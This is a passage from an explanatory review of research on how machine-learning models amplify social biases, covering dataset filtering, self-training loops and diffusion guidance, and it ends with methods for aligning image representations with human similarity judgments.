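Hall and colleagues suspected that the early peak occurred because inversion was easier to recognise than the objects. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted, and the object determined the group. The networks then weakened the link early in training. In another experiment, they blended two pictures into one, with one showing the class and the other the group. The networks weakened the link when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer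 than the class picture.

This may help explain why task-to-attribute amplification rose when Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in COCO pictures, which left the surrounding objects as the easiest clue to gender.

Amplification also depended on the size of the network. Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers, the width of the layers and the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In each case, amplification was lowest at intermediate values and higher at both extremes. They suggest that a network with too little capacity has to rely on whatever is easy to detect, here the inversion, while a network with a lot of capacity can recognise both the object and the inversion, and use the inversion to make its predictions more confident.

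Choosing the most accurate network does not guarantee the least bias amplification. Accuracy kept rising as networks were given more and wider layers, even where amplification also rose. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

More training data reduced amplification, but only beyond a certain point. Networks trained on very small samples also amplified less, probably because they had not learned the link between inversion and class. Overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification. The two rose together among the larger networks but moved in opposite directions among the smaller ones, so overconfidence cannot be a general explanation.

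These experiments give the clearest evidence that the relative visibility of group and label affects bias amplification, because Hall and colleagues varied it while holding the rest of the setup fixed. But the experiments used two classes, two artificial groups and small images. The finding is also hard to act on, because developers can't make gender less visible in the world, and measuring its visibility may require building a gender classifier, which many would rather not do.

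### Many weak clues

Some amplification occurs even when the classes are balanced and the most accurate classifier would produce none. For example, a set of kitchen photographs might show as many men as women. A clear view of the person is enough to identify their gender, but hundreds of background details, such as curtains or crockery, might each be slightly more common in the pictures of women, and a classifier should give each of them only a tiny weight.

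Leino and colleagues found that models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps to reduce errors, rely too heavily on weak clues like these when training examples are scarce. The excess tends to cancel out if the clues point equally in both directions, but if most of them point towards "woman", it adds up and the model over-predicts women. Leino and colleagues call this *feature-wise* bias amplification because it can be traced to particular features of the model.

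They demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which half the cases belonged to each class. Each class had one strong clue, and all the weak clues pointed to the same class. The model over-predicted that class more as the number of weak clues grew, and less with more training data. With 1,000 weak clues, the over-prediction reached 24.1 percentage points. A support vector machine, another simple type of classifier, showed the same bias when trained with gradient descent, but little bias when trained with a different procedure.

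If weak clues cause the bias, removing them should reduce it without making the model less accurate. Leino and colleagues tested this on a network that predicted whether faces in celebrity photographs were labeled "attractive". About half were, but the network over-predicted the label by 7.7 points. When they kept only the features with the most influence in each direction, the over-prediction fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. Results on other data were mixed. On a prostate cancer dataset, the over-prediction fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%, but on a colon cancer dataset the over-prediction barely changed.

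"Bias" in these experiments means predicting one class too often, regardless of who is in it. The result is relevant to gender and cooking only if the weak clues are themselves associated with gender. That is plausible, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that balancing the labels in COCO and imSitu did not reduce amplification, and they suspected that unlabelled details in the pictures were responsible.

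### One model for two groups

A more mathematical account comes from Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They define amplification by errors instead of correlations. A developer with data on two groups can train a separate model for each group or one model for both. Let R₁ and R₂ be the average squared errors on the two groups, f₁ and f₂ the separate models, and f the shared one. The measure is the ratio of two gaps in error:

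ADD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

Suppose the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 for the two groups, and the shared model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08, which gives a ratio of 2, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. A model could have a high ratio without linking either group to a particular label, so the theory is only indirectly relevant to the cooking example.

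The models in the theory use *ridge regression*, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. To study the effect of model size, Subramonian and colleagues randomly mix the original features into a chosen number of new ones, then learn one weight for each. The resulting model behaves like a very simple neural network with a fixed first layer. They assume that the features follow bell curves, and derive formulas for the errors as the numbers of examples, features and weights grow large together.

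The formulas predict amplification even when the two groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. In the experiments that confirm this, the groups differ in how the features relate to the answer, how much the features vary, or how noisy the answers are. Several conditions affect the ratio:

- With three features for every four examples, models with more weights than examples generally had ratios above 1, and models with fewer generally had ratios below 1.
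- When there were more features than examples, the ratio peaked where the number of weights equalled the number of examples, and it stayed above 1 in larger models.
- Large models amplified most when the number of features was close to the number of examples.
- A strong penalty on the weights, or a short training time, kept the ratio near 1.

For models with about as many weights as examples, the ratio fell below 1 and then rose above it during training. Stopping training at the right moment might therefore reduce the gap.

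Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification early in training, when the theory predicts almost none. Their small networks also amplified, while the theory's small models mostly narrowed the gap in errors. These results are compatible because they measure different things. A barely trained network may rely on an obvious group clue for its answers and still have much the same gap in errors as two separate networks that are also barely trained.

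Subramonian and colleagues also tested the theory on real image networks. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to classify each digit as below 5 or not. They made 5% of the labels wrong for red digits and 25% for green ones. When each colour had its own network, the one for green digits learned from poorer labels and did worse than the one for red digits. A single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, so it narrowed the gap, as the theory predicted.

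This supports the theory, but for a case where sharing a model reduces the disparity. The paper's main evidence for the conditions that cause amplification comes from artificial data that fit its assumptions. Subramonian and colleagues also note that models of this kind often cannot learn even a single unit of an ordinary neural network, so some causes of amplification may differ in real networks.

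### Rare groups and two kinds of mistake

Scarce data for one group can also widen a gap. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade short science answers from 13- and 14-year-olds in California. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on the typical question, fewer than 4% of their answers got the top score.

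Training reduces the average error over all answers, so a group that supplies less than 1% of them has little influence on the result. The model learns mostly from fluent speakers what a good answer looks like. It may therefore treat fluent phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge and mark down an English learner who makes the same point differently.

The study measures amplification as the growth in the gap between the two groups' rates of top scores, and splits it into two kinds of mistake:

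amplification = (FP_fluent − FP_learner) + (FN_learner − FN_fluent)

FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly gives the top score, and FN is the share that it wrongly gives a lower score. Suppose that 20% of fluent speakers' answers and 5% of English learners' answers deserve the top score. The model wrongly raises 2% of the fluent speakers' answers to the top score and wrongly lowers 1%, while for English learners it raises 1% and lowers 2%. The top-score rates become 21% and 4%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 17. One of the two extra points arises because fluent speakers get undeserved top scores more often, and the other because English learners miss deserved ones more often. The same two-point increase could come entirely from one kind of mistake, and a school might care a good deal about which kind it was.

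The gap grew on all five questions tested, by between 0.73 and 1.56 percentage points when averaged over ten training runs. Every increase was statistically significant but small, between 3% and 9% of the existing gap. The researchers kept only 1% of the available training data, about 1,400 answers per question, to imitate a test with few responses, so the result may not hold for a model with more data.

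Adding examples of the rare group partly tests this explanation. When the researchers added 20 more real top-scoring answers by English learners, amplification on one question fell from 0.97 points to 0.25, but on two others it barely fell or rose slightly. They also used GPT-4o, a language model, to rewrite strong answers by fluent speakers in the style of English learners. Adding 20 of these reduced amplification on four of the five questions, with little effect on overall accuracy. Scarcity probably contributes to amplification, but the uneven results suggest either that 20 answers were too few or that something else was also involved.

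### Settings that change the bias without retraining

A classifier's bias depends on how it turns probabilities into answers, and image generators similarly have adjustable settings for producing a picture. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied only the settings of this procedure, using the same trained models throughout. They measured bias as the share of generated pictures that matched the dominant pattern, such as a digit on its usual background colour.

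One setting is the *guidance scale*, which controls how strongly the picture follows the user's request. At each step, the model estimates how to change the picture with the request, s(request), and without it, s(none). It then combines the two:

s = (1 + w) s(request) − w s(none)

A higher w pushes the picture further towards whatever distinguishes pictures that match the request from pictures in general. Suppose men are 70% of the lawyers in the training data but half of all the people in it. In an idealised case where only gender varies, w = 1 would change the odds from 0.7 : 0.3 to 0.7² : 0.3², so about 84% of the generated lawyers would be men. Real generators follow this arithmetic only roughly, but it shows how guidance can strengthen an association that the model has learned accurately.

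The experiments showed the same pattern. In models trained on coloured digits and on faces whose age was closely tied to gender, low guidance combined with few steps could produce less bias than the training data contained, while high guidance produced more. Using more steps or adding extra noise along the way also tended to increase the bias. Roos and colleagues hypothesize that using few steps introduces errors that push some pictures away from the dominant pattern.

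Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for portraits of a lawyer. The share of pictures matching the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on the number of generation steps. As the steps increased, image quality soon stopped improving, but the share kept rising. This shows that the number of steps affects the bias, but not that the model amplified the bias in its training data. They did not estimate the share of men among the lawyers in that data, which is difficult because training captions are much more detailed than a short request.

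### Training on a model's own answers

Each of these mechanisms amplifies correlations only up to a point, unless the model's answers become part of the next model's training data. This could happen if people use a model to tag their photographs and post them online, and a company later collects the tagged photographs to train a new version.

Taori and Hashimoto simulated this with imSitu. They first trained a model on 20,000 human-labelled pictures. In each later round they added 5,000 pictures, some with the original human labels and the rest with labels from the latest model, and trained a new model from scratch on all the pictures so far. They tracked the activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people. Women's share was about 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the predicted share was 97% when the model had labelled four-fifths of the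 new pictures, and 95% when it had labelled half. In activities where men were the majority, the predictions moved towards men.

The drift is not inevitable. In a second simulation, half of the pictures were of dogs, and the measure of bias was the share that the model labelled as dogs. After 90 rounds, that share had risen by 0.8 percentage points when four-fifths of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when half did. Accuracy improved over the same period because the training set was growing.

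A formula in the paper helps to explain the difference. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data, let m be the number of human-labelled pictures added in each round, and let k be the number that the model labels. If δ does not grow as the dataset gets larger, the total amplification can never exceed

((m + k) / m) × δ

When four-fifths of the labels come from models, the limit is five times δ, and when half do, it is twice δ. The dog classifier started with a very small δ, so its bias could not grow much. The imSitu model started with women's share about 20 points too high, and even doubling that error would take the share past 100%, so the formula sets no useful limit for that model.

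The size of δ depends partly on whether a model behaves as if it were guessing in proportion. When a classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, its answers on unclear pictures can fall in roughly the same proportions as the training labels, even though it always gives its top answer. Taori and Hashimoto used this idea to stabilise a language model that completed sentences by searching for the most likely text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in its completions, a rough measure of repetition, had risen from 2.5 to 5.7. When they deliberately overfitted the model, the final average was 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text.

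This result makes it harder to accept overfitting, the cause Jia and colleagues suspected, as a general cause of amplification. In their experiment, overfitting came with more extreme probabilities, while in this one it made the outputs more stable. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither settles whether overfitting generally causes amplification.

Amplification also need not make a language model's outputs more harmful. An automatic classifier rated about 23% of the original sentence endings as toxic. For the model that searched for the most likely text, the share started at 14.5% and fell to 11.5%, so its outputs moved further from the data by becoming less toxic. The share stayed at 14.5% for a model that sampled its words more randomly.

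The formula also shows that adding more human labels in each round of the loop lowers the limit on amplification, and that without any human labels there is no limit. But the simulation draws these labels from the same source as the original data, in which women already make up about 70% of the people in the activities that Taori and Hashimoto followed. The labels can therefore keep a model closer to 70%, but they don't push it any lower.

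## Is training on raw data free of human judgment?

Training on raw data still depends on human judgment. It leaves out people's similarity judgments and preferences, but people decide which pictures to make, what words go with them and which ones to use for training. Models trained this way can pick up social biases even without labels, though how much they pick up depends heavily on the pictures and the training method.

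### From photograph to training set

A model can learn from a photograph of a man frying eggs only if someone chose to take it and post it publicly. People make these choices differently for men and women. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) cites an analysis of OpenImages, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Women appeared more often than men in homes and hotels, and men more often in industrial and construction scenes. We can't tell from the counts alone whether men and women spend their time that way or photographers just prefer those scenes.

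The picture also needs a caption, and large collections of captioned images mostly use alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the image. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that on the million most popular websites, 22.1% of home-page images have no alt-text, and 10.9% of the images with alt-text have something useless, such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text to attract search engines, so whether the caption for the eggs mentions a man, a chef or only a frying pan depends on what the site owner wanted from it. Dataset builders may then change the captions again. For example, the creators of CC 12M edited out mentions of social groups or names to reduce bias, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025).

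If the dataset has categories, someone has to choose them. ImageNet is a large collection of web pictures that people sorted into categories, and researchers have used it for years to train and test image models. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found in 2019 that ImageNet's labels for people included racial slurs and sexual insults. Other researchers later removed 2,702 of the 2,800 categories for people, as Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) note in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*.

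Someone also has to decide which label is correct. For COCO, some researchers take a person's gender from the captions, while others ask annotators to judge it from the picture. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two methods agree on only 66.3% of the images. Some of the disagreement may come from captions that just say "person", which Cabello and colleagues count as neutral. Still, a model that gets every gender right by one method would make many mistakes by the other.

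### What the filter keeps

Because so many web captions are useless, dataset builders filter them, often with CLIP, which turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. The filter computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, and keeps pairs that score above a threshold. LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs, includes only those above 0.3. In DataComp, a benchmark for comparing datasets, the filter keeps the best-matching 30%. Researchers chose these thresholds because the resulting models did well on tests such as naming the objects in ImageNet pictures, so a "high-quality" pair is one that helps with those tests.

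Hong and colleagues ran this filter on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool. To estimate who was in the pictures, they used Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 and found about 11,000 with exactly one face. There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. This change came from a difference of only 3.8 percentage points between the pass rates for men's and women's pictures. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, because a group that was already underrepresented became more so.

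Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often when they mentioned men, while those containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women. English captions made up 35.5% of the pool before filtering and would make up about 57% afterwards, because 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all captions.

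Race showed a different pattern. The researchers grouped faces by their resemblance to reference photographs. About two-thirds fell into the white group, but these passed less often than faces in the Latino and Black groups. Faces in the Asian group passed least often. All of these group labels are software guesses, which are less accurate for some people than for others. Hong and colleagues note that the differences in pass rates may also partly reflect how carefully different websites write their captions.

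A group's pass rate is also a poor guide to how well the resulting model will perform on that group. Black men had the highest pass rate, at 35%. Yet *DataComp* (2023) reports that models trained on filtered data misclassified 20.7% of Black men as women on one set of faces, compared with 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men. The training pictures had blurred faces, which may have contributed to these errors.

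A CLIP filter also passes one model's associations on to the next. Taori and Hashimoto simulated a loop in which an older model labels pictures for a newer one. With a CLIP filter, the older model selects the pictures instead, and it can leave out the picture of the man with the eggs if the caption doesn't match what the model has learned about kitchens.

### Associations without labels

Steed and Caliskan tested whether a model trained on pictures without captions or labels picks up social associations from them. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people match words or pictures as fast as they can and tend to be quicker with pairs they already associate. Like Caliskan and colleagues (2017), who had adapted the test to word embeddings, they replaced reaction times with similarities between the lists of numbers that represent the words or pictures.

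To test whether a model links men with careers and women with families, they collect pictures of all four. Let A be the career pictures and B the family pictures. Each picture w of a man or a woman gets a score

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two representations, and the means run over the pictures a in A and b in B. A positive score means that w lies closer to the career pictures. The size of the bias is

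d = (mean score of the men − mean score of the women) / standard deviation of all the scores

For example, if the men average 0.05, the women average −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d is 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect. The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the gender labels that give a bigger gap than the real labels do.

They tested two models that had learned from ImageNet's pictures without the labels. One, iGPT, learns by predicting the next pixel. The other, SimCLRv2, makes altered copies of each picture and learns to give copies of the same picture similar representations.

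Eight of the 15 human biases tested appeared in at least one of the two models. Both models associated pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, careers with men and families with women, and tools with white people and weapons with Black people. Only iGPT associated pleasantness more with thin people than with overweight people (effect size 1.67). The researchers counted any result with a p-value below 0.1 as positive, so 30 tests (15 per model) should produce about three positives by chance. They found 13, too many to attribute to chance, although the tests are not fully independent.

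Steed and Caliskan also cropped artificial portraits below the neck and had iGPT fill in the rest. Of the completions for women, 52.5% showed a bikini or low-cut top. For men, 7.5% of the completions were shirtless or had a low-cut top, and 42.5% showed a suit or other work clothes. The demonstration used only ten faces, with eight completions each.

The association test is sensitive to the choice of pictures. With six pictures each of European Americans and African Americans, iGPT showed no significant bias, and the effect size was −0.62, in the opposite direction to the human bias. With 40 pictures of each group from a different search, the effect size was 1.16, in the same direction as the human bias. A result near zero can therefore just mean that the test used too few pictures.

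A positive result can also be misleading. In *A study on the distribution of social biases*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran the test on untrained networks with random weights, and it still detected 13 social biases. They then made the pictures of the groups or objects under test unrecognisable by scrambling the pixels, and 11 of the 13 biases remained. Brightness is a likely reason, because the pleasant pictures contain more bright pixels, and so do the pictures of people with light skin.

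Steed and Caliskan did not vary the training data either, so they could not show where the associations came from. Their test also measures associations, not whether the model amplifies them. The results are good evidence that models trained without labels can still have social biases, but weak evidence about how much bias any one model has.

### Labels or pictures?

Goyal and colleagues at Meta found that training without labels can also produce much fairer models. They trained networks on a billion unlabelled, randomly chosen public Instagram pictures and compared them with networks trained on ImageNet. In one test, they matched each of 2,982 face pictures to the most similar face in a separate collection and checked whether the two people had the same gender.

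| Training | Correct for women | Correct for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24 points |
| ImageNet without labels | 62.1% | 93.0% | 31 points |
| Instagram without labels | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9 points |
| Instagram without labels, larger network | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2 points |

There is strong evidence that training on uncurated web pictures doesn't have to produce unfair models. The larger network trained on Instagram pictures almost closed the gap in accuracy because its results for women improved. It was right for 90.3% of darker-skinned women, compared with 58.2% for the network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures.

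But removing the labels doesn't seem to have closed the gap. The two ImageNet networks best isolate the effect of labels because they have the same design and learned from the same collection, and the gap was wider in the network trained without labels. It narrowed when the researchers changed the pictures, and again when they enlarged the network. Goyal and colleagues credit the diversity of the Instagram pictures, which came from 192 countries. People had shaped this dataset too, since Instagram users decided what to post and the researchers left out posts from the European Union to comply with its privacy law.

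Training without labels did appear to make networks less likely to describe people in insulting terms. The researchers first trained every network further to name objects. The ImageNet network originally trained with labels then assigned animal names such as "swine" or "ape" to 6.0% of lighter-skinned women, compared with 0.2% for the one trained without labels and 0.1% for the larger Instagram network. However, the Instagram network used "face" or "people" for about 90% of the women but fewer than 60% of the men. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this is because Instagram has more pictures of women. They did not test whether the networks strongly linked women with kitchens, and equal accuracy on faces wouldn't rule that out.

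Sirotkin and colleagues kept the pictures and the network design fixed and varied the training task. They ran 39 association tests on 11 networks trained on ImageNet without labels. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, a network trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated showed no biases in its final representations. Contrastive networks, which learn to place altered copies of the same picture close together, showed between 8 and 12 biases.

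The problem with untrained networks makes these totals hard to interpret, but the differences between networks are more informative because all were tested on the same pictures. The difference between contrastive and non-contrastive networks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and rested on five networks of each kind. One non-contrastive network, trained to work out the relative positions of image patches, was among the most biased. It was also one of the least accurate, so the extra bias is not simply a by-product of higher accuracy. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that contrastive training strengthens accidental resemblances between pictures of a group and pictures of some attribute.

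*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that vision transformers, a newer type of network, could show opposite biases even when trained on the same data. The training task and the model's design and size all had significant effects on their biases.

### More data from the same web

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger datasets help in general, as the result with a billion diverse pictures might suggest. They compared 14 CLIP models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs. For each of 597 standardised portraits, the models chose one of eight descriptions: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

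The effect depended on the size of the model. In the larger models, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" was 65 percentage points higher with the bigger dataset, and the share of Latino men 69 points higher. In the smaller models, these shares fell by 20 and 47 points, but one small model still labelled 80% of Black men as criminals, down from 99%.

The finding about larger models rests on a single design, and only one version of it was trained on the bigger dataset. The two datasets also differ in filtering as well as size, because the builders of LAION-2B lowered the filter's threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. The models had to choose from a list with only one acceptable answer, so the experiment shows which insult a model applies to whom, but not how often it would label anyone a criminal if it had ordinary alternatives.

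*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier audit that Birhane also worked on, had partly different results. Scores for "criminal" also rose with the larger dataset, about fivefold for Black men. But the score for "human being" halved, while in the later study, models trained on more data were better at choosing that label for every group. The earlier team also examined the captions, and the Mozilla Foundation reports that hateful and stereotyped content was nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset.

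More data brought CLIP's impressions of faces closer to people's, and Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, report that this also holds for the overall structure of those impressions. A more recent study of CLIP, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, used 26 association tests across pictures and text and found that the choice of training data predicts a model's biases. This is compatible with evidence that models can learn opposite biases from the same data, because a factor can predict bias across many models without determining it in each one.

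### Does the bias carry over to later tasks?

Developers usually *fine-tune* such a model before using it, meaning they train it further for a particular task. This step might remove bias from the original training.

Cabello and colleagues studied this with three families of models that combine pictures and text. To measure bias before fine-tuning, they hid the gendered words in captions and had the models fill them in. They also trained a version of each model further on captions with words like "person" in place of words like "woman". Then they fine-tuned both versions on tasks such as answering questions about pictures, and measured amplification again.

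They concluded that bias amplification before fine-tuning is independent of bias amplification after it. The extra round changed amplification before fine-tuning but had no consistent effect on amplification afterwards. On one set of questions, it reduced amplification in one model and increased it in another. But for most of the models, it narrowed the difference in accuracy between men, women and people of unstated gender on some tasks.

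"Independent" may be too strong, because most of the results come from a single run and amplification scores vary a good deal between runs. The researchers also measured task-to-attribute amplification before fine-tuning but attribute-to-task amplification when they tested question answering. The two can change differently even within one model, so a weak relation between them is not surprising. It is safer to conclude that a developer can't assume a fine-tuned model is fair or unfair based on its base model's score.

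### Why data alone can't settle a generalization

Every learner needs an inductive bias, so no model is purely data-driven. Cabello and colleagues cite Mitchell (1980) for this need, and a simple counting argument can demonstrate it.

Suppose a program must learn a yes-or-no label for each of N different kinds of case and has seen the correct answer for n of them. It could label the rest in 2^(N − n) ways, all of which fit the data perfectly. For any unseen case, half of these labelings assign yes and half assign no, so a program with no preference among them can only guess at random.

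With pictures of cooking, there might be four kinds of case: a man or a woman, with or without a stove. The training pictures show that a woman at a stove is cooking, and that a woman without one and a man without one are not. They include no men at stoves. Two rules fit:

- anyone at a stove is cooking
- a woman at a stove is cooking, and nobody else is

The data fit both rules. A program that favors rules with fewer conditions will select the first, and one that predicts cooking only for combinations it has already seen will select the second.

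Methods for training on raw data still contain human preferences. SimCLRv2's designers decided that cropping, blurring or recolouring a picture should barely change its representation. In effect, they made one similarity judgment and applied it to every picture. The rotation network's designers chose differently, and their network showed fewer biases on the association tests.

Every learner must have some preference, but that preference need not have anything to do with social groups. Both programs in the example have an inductive bias, but only the second has tied cooking to gender. A program that learns to tell ferns from mosses needs an inductive bias too. Datasets also differ in how biased they are, even though people had a hand in all of them. The gender gap in Goyal and colleagues' test ranged from 31 points to 2.

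## How are representations aligned with human similarity judgments, and what does that change?

Image models mostly did not become more human-like as they got better at their usual tasks. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave the odd-one-out task to a wide range of models and compared the results with people's answers. A model's accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet pictures was almost unrelated to how often it agreed with people (correlation 0.099). Making networks larger or changing their design had essentially no effect on agreement.

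The human answers came from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Online workers had supplied 1.46 million odd-one-out answers at the time of that study, and the public dataset now holds 4.7 million from 12,340 people. Some triplets are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer. The dataset includes 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets, collected to measure how much people differ. Based on these, even the best possible predictor is estimated to match people's answers only about 67% of the time.

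Models agreed with people considerably more often when they were trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. But Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough.

Later work is consistent with that conclusion. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested six vision transformers, including the recent DINOv3, and found that the models generally agreed less with people about broad categories than about fine visual detail. Models that agreed more with people about broad categories also tended to have internal features that people found easier to interpret, though six models are too few to establish a general rule. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more alike, and found that 12 widely used models agreed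 with them only partly.

A likely reason is that the usual training tasks don't reward a human-like layout. A model trained to name objects must separate tabby cats from raccoons, but placing tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons doesn't improve its score.

### Changing the layout without losing the neighbours

The simplest remedy leaves the network alone and adjusts only the list of numbers it produces. If x is the list for a picture, the adjusted list is

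x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights that mixes the entries of x, and b shifts the result. This is called an *affine map*. Researchers choose W and b so that the adjusted similarities predict people's odd-one-out answers. For each answer, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the pair people considered most alike. In the earlier example with the lizard, the dog and the fern, the model gave the lizard and the dog a probability of 0.24, for a loss of 1.41. Raising the probability to 0.7 would cut the loss to 0.36.

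*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) found that this naive version makes models agree more with people but do worse at other tasks. The three objects in a THINGS triplet are chosen at random, so people's answers mostly reflect broad categories, such as animals and food. They contain little information about which two breeds of dog look alike, so the map can scramble those finer distinctions and still fit people's answers. To measure this, the researchers found each picture's nearest neighbour in a set of 50,000 ImageNet pictures before and after applying the map. The neighbour stayed the same for only 12.2% of the pictures.

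Their solution, the *gLocal transform*, minimises three terms together:

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − wI‖²

L_global is the average loss on people's answers. L_local compares each picture's similarities to all the others before and after the change, and is larger when close neighbours move apart. In the last term, I is the table that leaves a list unchanged and w is the average of W's diagonal entries, so the term penalises any change other than a uniform rescaling. The settings α and λ control each term's weight.

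With gLocal, 76.3% of the pictures kept their nearest neighbour. The penalty on W accounted for most of this, since a version without L_local still preserved 73.7%. gLocal agreed with people only slightly less than the naive map did. Models also got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at spotting pictures that didn't belong in a set.

The transform mainly changed the coarse layout of the representations. The gLocal version resembled the naive one in the ten directions of greatest variation but stayed closer to the original model in the others.

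### AligNet, step by step

An affine map can rearrange what a network has already extracted from a picture. Changing what the network extracts requires further training of the network itself, and the human data were too limited for that. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks directly on the THINGS answers, the networks overfitted, and their accuracy on a later ImageNet task almost always fell below that of the base model.

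Their alternative is AligNet, which *Nature* published in November 2025. It uses human answers to adjust one model, the *teacher*, which then produces a much larger set of answers to train other models, the *students*:

1. **Estimate how sure people are.** A single answer doesn't record whether the choice was easy. A statistical model therefore estimates a position for each THINGS object and the uncertainty around it, draws 50 sets of positions and averages the choices they predict. For the knife, the table and the candelabra, the result might be probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for the three possible pairs. These are called *soft targets*.
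2. **Align the teacher.** The teacher is a version of SigLIP, a model that learned to match web pictures with captions. An affine map adjusts its representations to fit the soft targets, with the same penalty on W as in gLocal. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS triplets rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
3. **Group new pictures.** The aligned teacher represents about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, and a standard clustering method sorts them into groups of similar pictures. It doesn't use ImageNet's labels.
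4. **Make new triplets.** Each triplet has two pictures from one group and one from another. The main experiments used 10 million triplets. Completely random triplets gave consistently worse students.
5. **Label the triplets.** For each triplet, the teacher calculates a probability that each pair is the most alike.
6. **Train the student.** The student's own similarities give another set of probabilities, and training adjusts the whole network to bring them closer to the teacher's. This is known as *distillation*.

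For a batch of B triplets, the student minimises

(1/B) Σ_triplets Σ_pairs q_T ln(q_T / q_S) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here q_T and q_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a pair. Suppose the teacher gives the lizard-dog pair 0.7, the lizard-fern pair 0.2, and the dog-fern pair 0.1. If the student gives the same pairs 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, the triplet adds about 0.5 to the sum. If training changes the student's values to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the triplet adds only 0.03. It adds zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

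The last term is the penalty that keeps the student near its pretrained state. It adds up the squared changes between the network's parameters before this training, θ₀, and its current parameters, θ. A larger λ penalizes these changes more, which keeps the student closer to what it originally learned.

Student models need much of what they learn in pretraining. A network trained from scratch on AligNet triplets reached about 27% accuracy on ImageNet with one labelled example per category, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP model of the same size.

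Human judgments influence the students only through the teacher, whose map was fitted to people's judgments about 1,854 objects. People answered none of the 10 million triplets used to train the students.

### Agreement with people

THINGS answers mostly concern broad categories, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new test set, *Levels*, from 473 people. Each triplet contains pictures from three different categories (coarse), a single category (fine), or two categories (class-boundary). Five people picked the odd one out in each triplet, and a model agrees with people if it picks the same picture as the majority.

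The students improved most on coarse triplets. They agreed with the majority between 35% and 57% of the time before AligNet, and between 66% and 69% afterwards. The researchers also trained students with a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgments, but kept the rest of the method the same. The table shows the results on coarse triplets for five of the seven students.

| Student | Original training | Before | After unaligned teacher | After aligned teacher |
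|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | Matching pictures and captions | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv1 | Pictures without labels | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
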